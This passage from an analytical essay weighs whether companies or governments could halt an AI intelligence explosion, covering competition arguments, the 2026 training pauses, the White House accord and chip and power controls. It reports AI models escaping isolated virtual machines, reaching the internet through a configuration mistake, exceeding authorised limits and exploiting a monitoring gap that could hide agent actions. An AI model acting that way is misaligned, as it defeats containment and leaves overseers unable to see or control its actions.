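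The argument holds only if at least one competitor is close behind and will keep going, and if the advantage of winning outweighs the danger. Each competitor may then continue even if all of them would prefer that everyone stopped. The argument is weaker if the competitors can check on each other, because each can then promise to stop if the others do.

How much ground a company loses by stopping depends on how fast its rivals are moving. If they are progressing at an ordinary pace, a two-week pause shortens the company's lead by two weeks. If they are also in the middle of an explosion and make a year's progress every four weeks, they make six months' progress during the same pause. A company would therefore lose the least ground by stopping while it was the only one with AI able to drive an explosion.

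Theft could quickly remove that opportunity. Christiano argues that AI companies are not secure enough to keep very powerful systems from leaking. If a company built such a system and then delayed using it for safety reasons, a foreign government might steal it and carry on. Zvi quotes him as saying that slowing down in the middle of an explosion would therefore be "very costly and painful".

Christiano wants companies to slow down before an intelligence explosion. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him on the companies' work on better algorithms: "I think they should stop that right now." He would have them resume once they can protect their models and research secrets. According to Christiano and Wiblin, this would let them slow down later, when it matters most.

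This partly answers Vinge, since a company that improves its security keeps more of its lead when it stops. But competitors who ignore an early pause catch up in the meantime. Christiano also accepts that not using AI while others do carries risks, according to BetaKit.

Dean Ball, the OpenAI employee who distinguishes weak from strong recursion, wants laws to keep people in control of AI companies and supports embedded evaluators, but he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI. He argues in Hyperdimensional that companies need increasingly capable AI to monitor agents, protect their computers and study how to make models safe. A complete halt would slow that work too. Christiano's proposal would slow it less, because companies could keep using existing models for safety and security while they stopped developing better algorithms.

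### The pauses of 2026

Companies did stop some of their work in 2026, which counts against the strongest form of Vinge's argument.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models to prepare them for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber tests and its riskier training environments | The training environments for several weeks |
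| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Until 1 October |

OpenAI announced the August pause after discovering its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. The September pause followed another incident, in which a research model used a configuration mistake to get limited internet access. Most reports date this to 20 September, but NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September.

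The September pause is the better test because it also covered OpenAI's internal use of its best models. A company that stops training but lets its models keep writing code and designing experiments has only partly interrupted the loop. For the same reason, withholding a model from the public would not necessarily slow an explosion. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to the report, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The company could still use what it had learned from building the model.

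OpenAI used the September pause to strengthen its containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline training environments and a test in which its strongest models tried to break out. The models found ways to escape isolated virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company fixed these flaws before resuming training without internet access.

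OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. A competitor that wanted to pause only for as long as OpenAI did would have been misled for three weeks. Independent checks were also incomplete. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that earlier in the year they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

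These pauses show that competition does not always prevent a company from stopping, at least when its managers see an immediate danger and expect to start again soon. OpenAI also remained competitive, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest training run. But nobody has tested whether a company would stop for a year, stop while it knew a rival was pulling ahead, or obey an outside order to stop. No AI system is known to have tried to prevent these pauses, so they don't show what would happen if one did.

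Anthropic's pause is even weaker evidence about whether an explosion can be stopped, because the company stopped only some kinds of training. A partial pause of a few weeks would hardly show up in METR's later estimate of the company's pace, but the pause clearly did not end the acceleration.

On 12 September, Amodei proposed broader measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and in October it gave METR employees access to its internal systems. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, while Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down. So companies agreed most readily to the step that would not require anyone to stop. In mid-November, Christiano was still asking them to halt work on algorithms.

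The US government did not want to force AI companies to slow down. On 26 September President Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later he promised never to "stifle" AI and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Auditors might help detect an intelligence explosion, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so it gives nobody the power to stop one. In October Trump chose his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

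Vinge was therefore wrong if he meant nobody would ever stop, but the events of 2026 fit his view that no government would impose a lasting halt. The US president refused to impose one even though several leading AI executives had publicly said the industry should slow down.

### Control over chips and electricity

A government that wanted to stop an intelligence explosion would have a large advantage, because leading AI research depends on hardware that is difficult to make or hide. One Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. A few companies and governments buy them in huge numbers. The Colossus 2 data center, at about 946 megawatts, needs roughly as much electricity as 800,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph a site of that size, and the power company knows where it is.

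Authorities could restrict new chips, inspect the data centres that use existing ones, or cut off their electricity. Restricting new chips would work too slowly if better algorithms drove the explosion, because the algorithms could run on chips companies already owned. Cutting the power would work at once, but it would also stop every other service in the building. Inspectors could target the AI research more precisely if they could tell what the chips were doing.

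The Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* proposes building a fully verifiable data centre, which could help rivals confirm that a site was keeping to an agreement. It also recommends that US intelligence agencies find ways to monitor other countries' computing without their cooperation. Both measures would weaken Vinge's argument by making it harder to continue AI development in secret.

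The same proposals include measures to extend the US lead in AI. A longer lead would give American companies more time to pause before anyone overtook them. But competitors who saw the lead growing might rush to catch up, and they might doubt that the leader would use the time to pause.

Controlling hardware also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a model that now takes a 946-megawatt data centre to train would take about 35 megawatts in three years and four megawatts in five. An explosion that made five years of this progress in five months would cut the requirement to four megawatts before most governments could rewrite their rules. The owners of the largest data centres could still train much better models, but many more people could train one as capable as the model that had caused the alarm.

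Christiano's proposal to stop work on algorithms would slow this decline. However, it would be harder to enforce than a limit on chips, which inspectors can count in a data centre, because a researcher can write down a better algorithm in a few pages and take it to another company or country.
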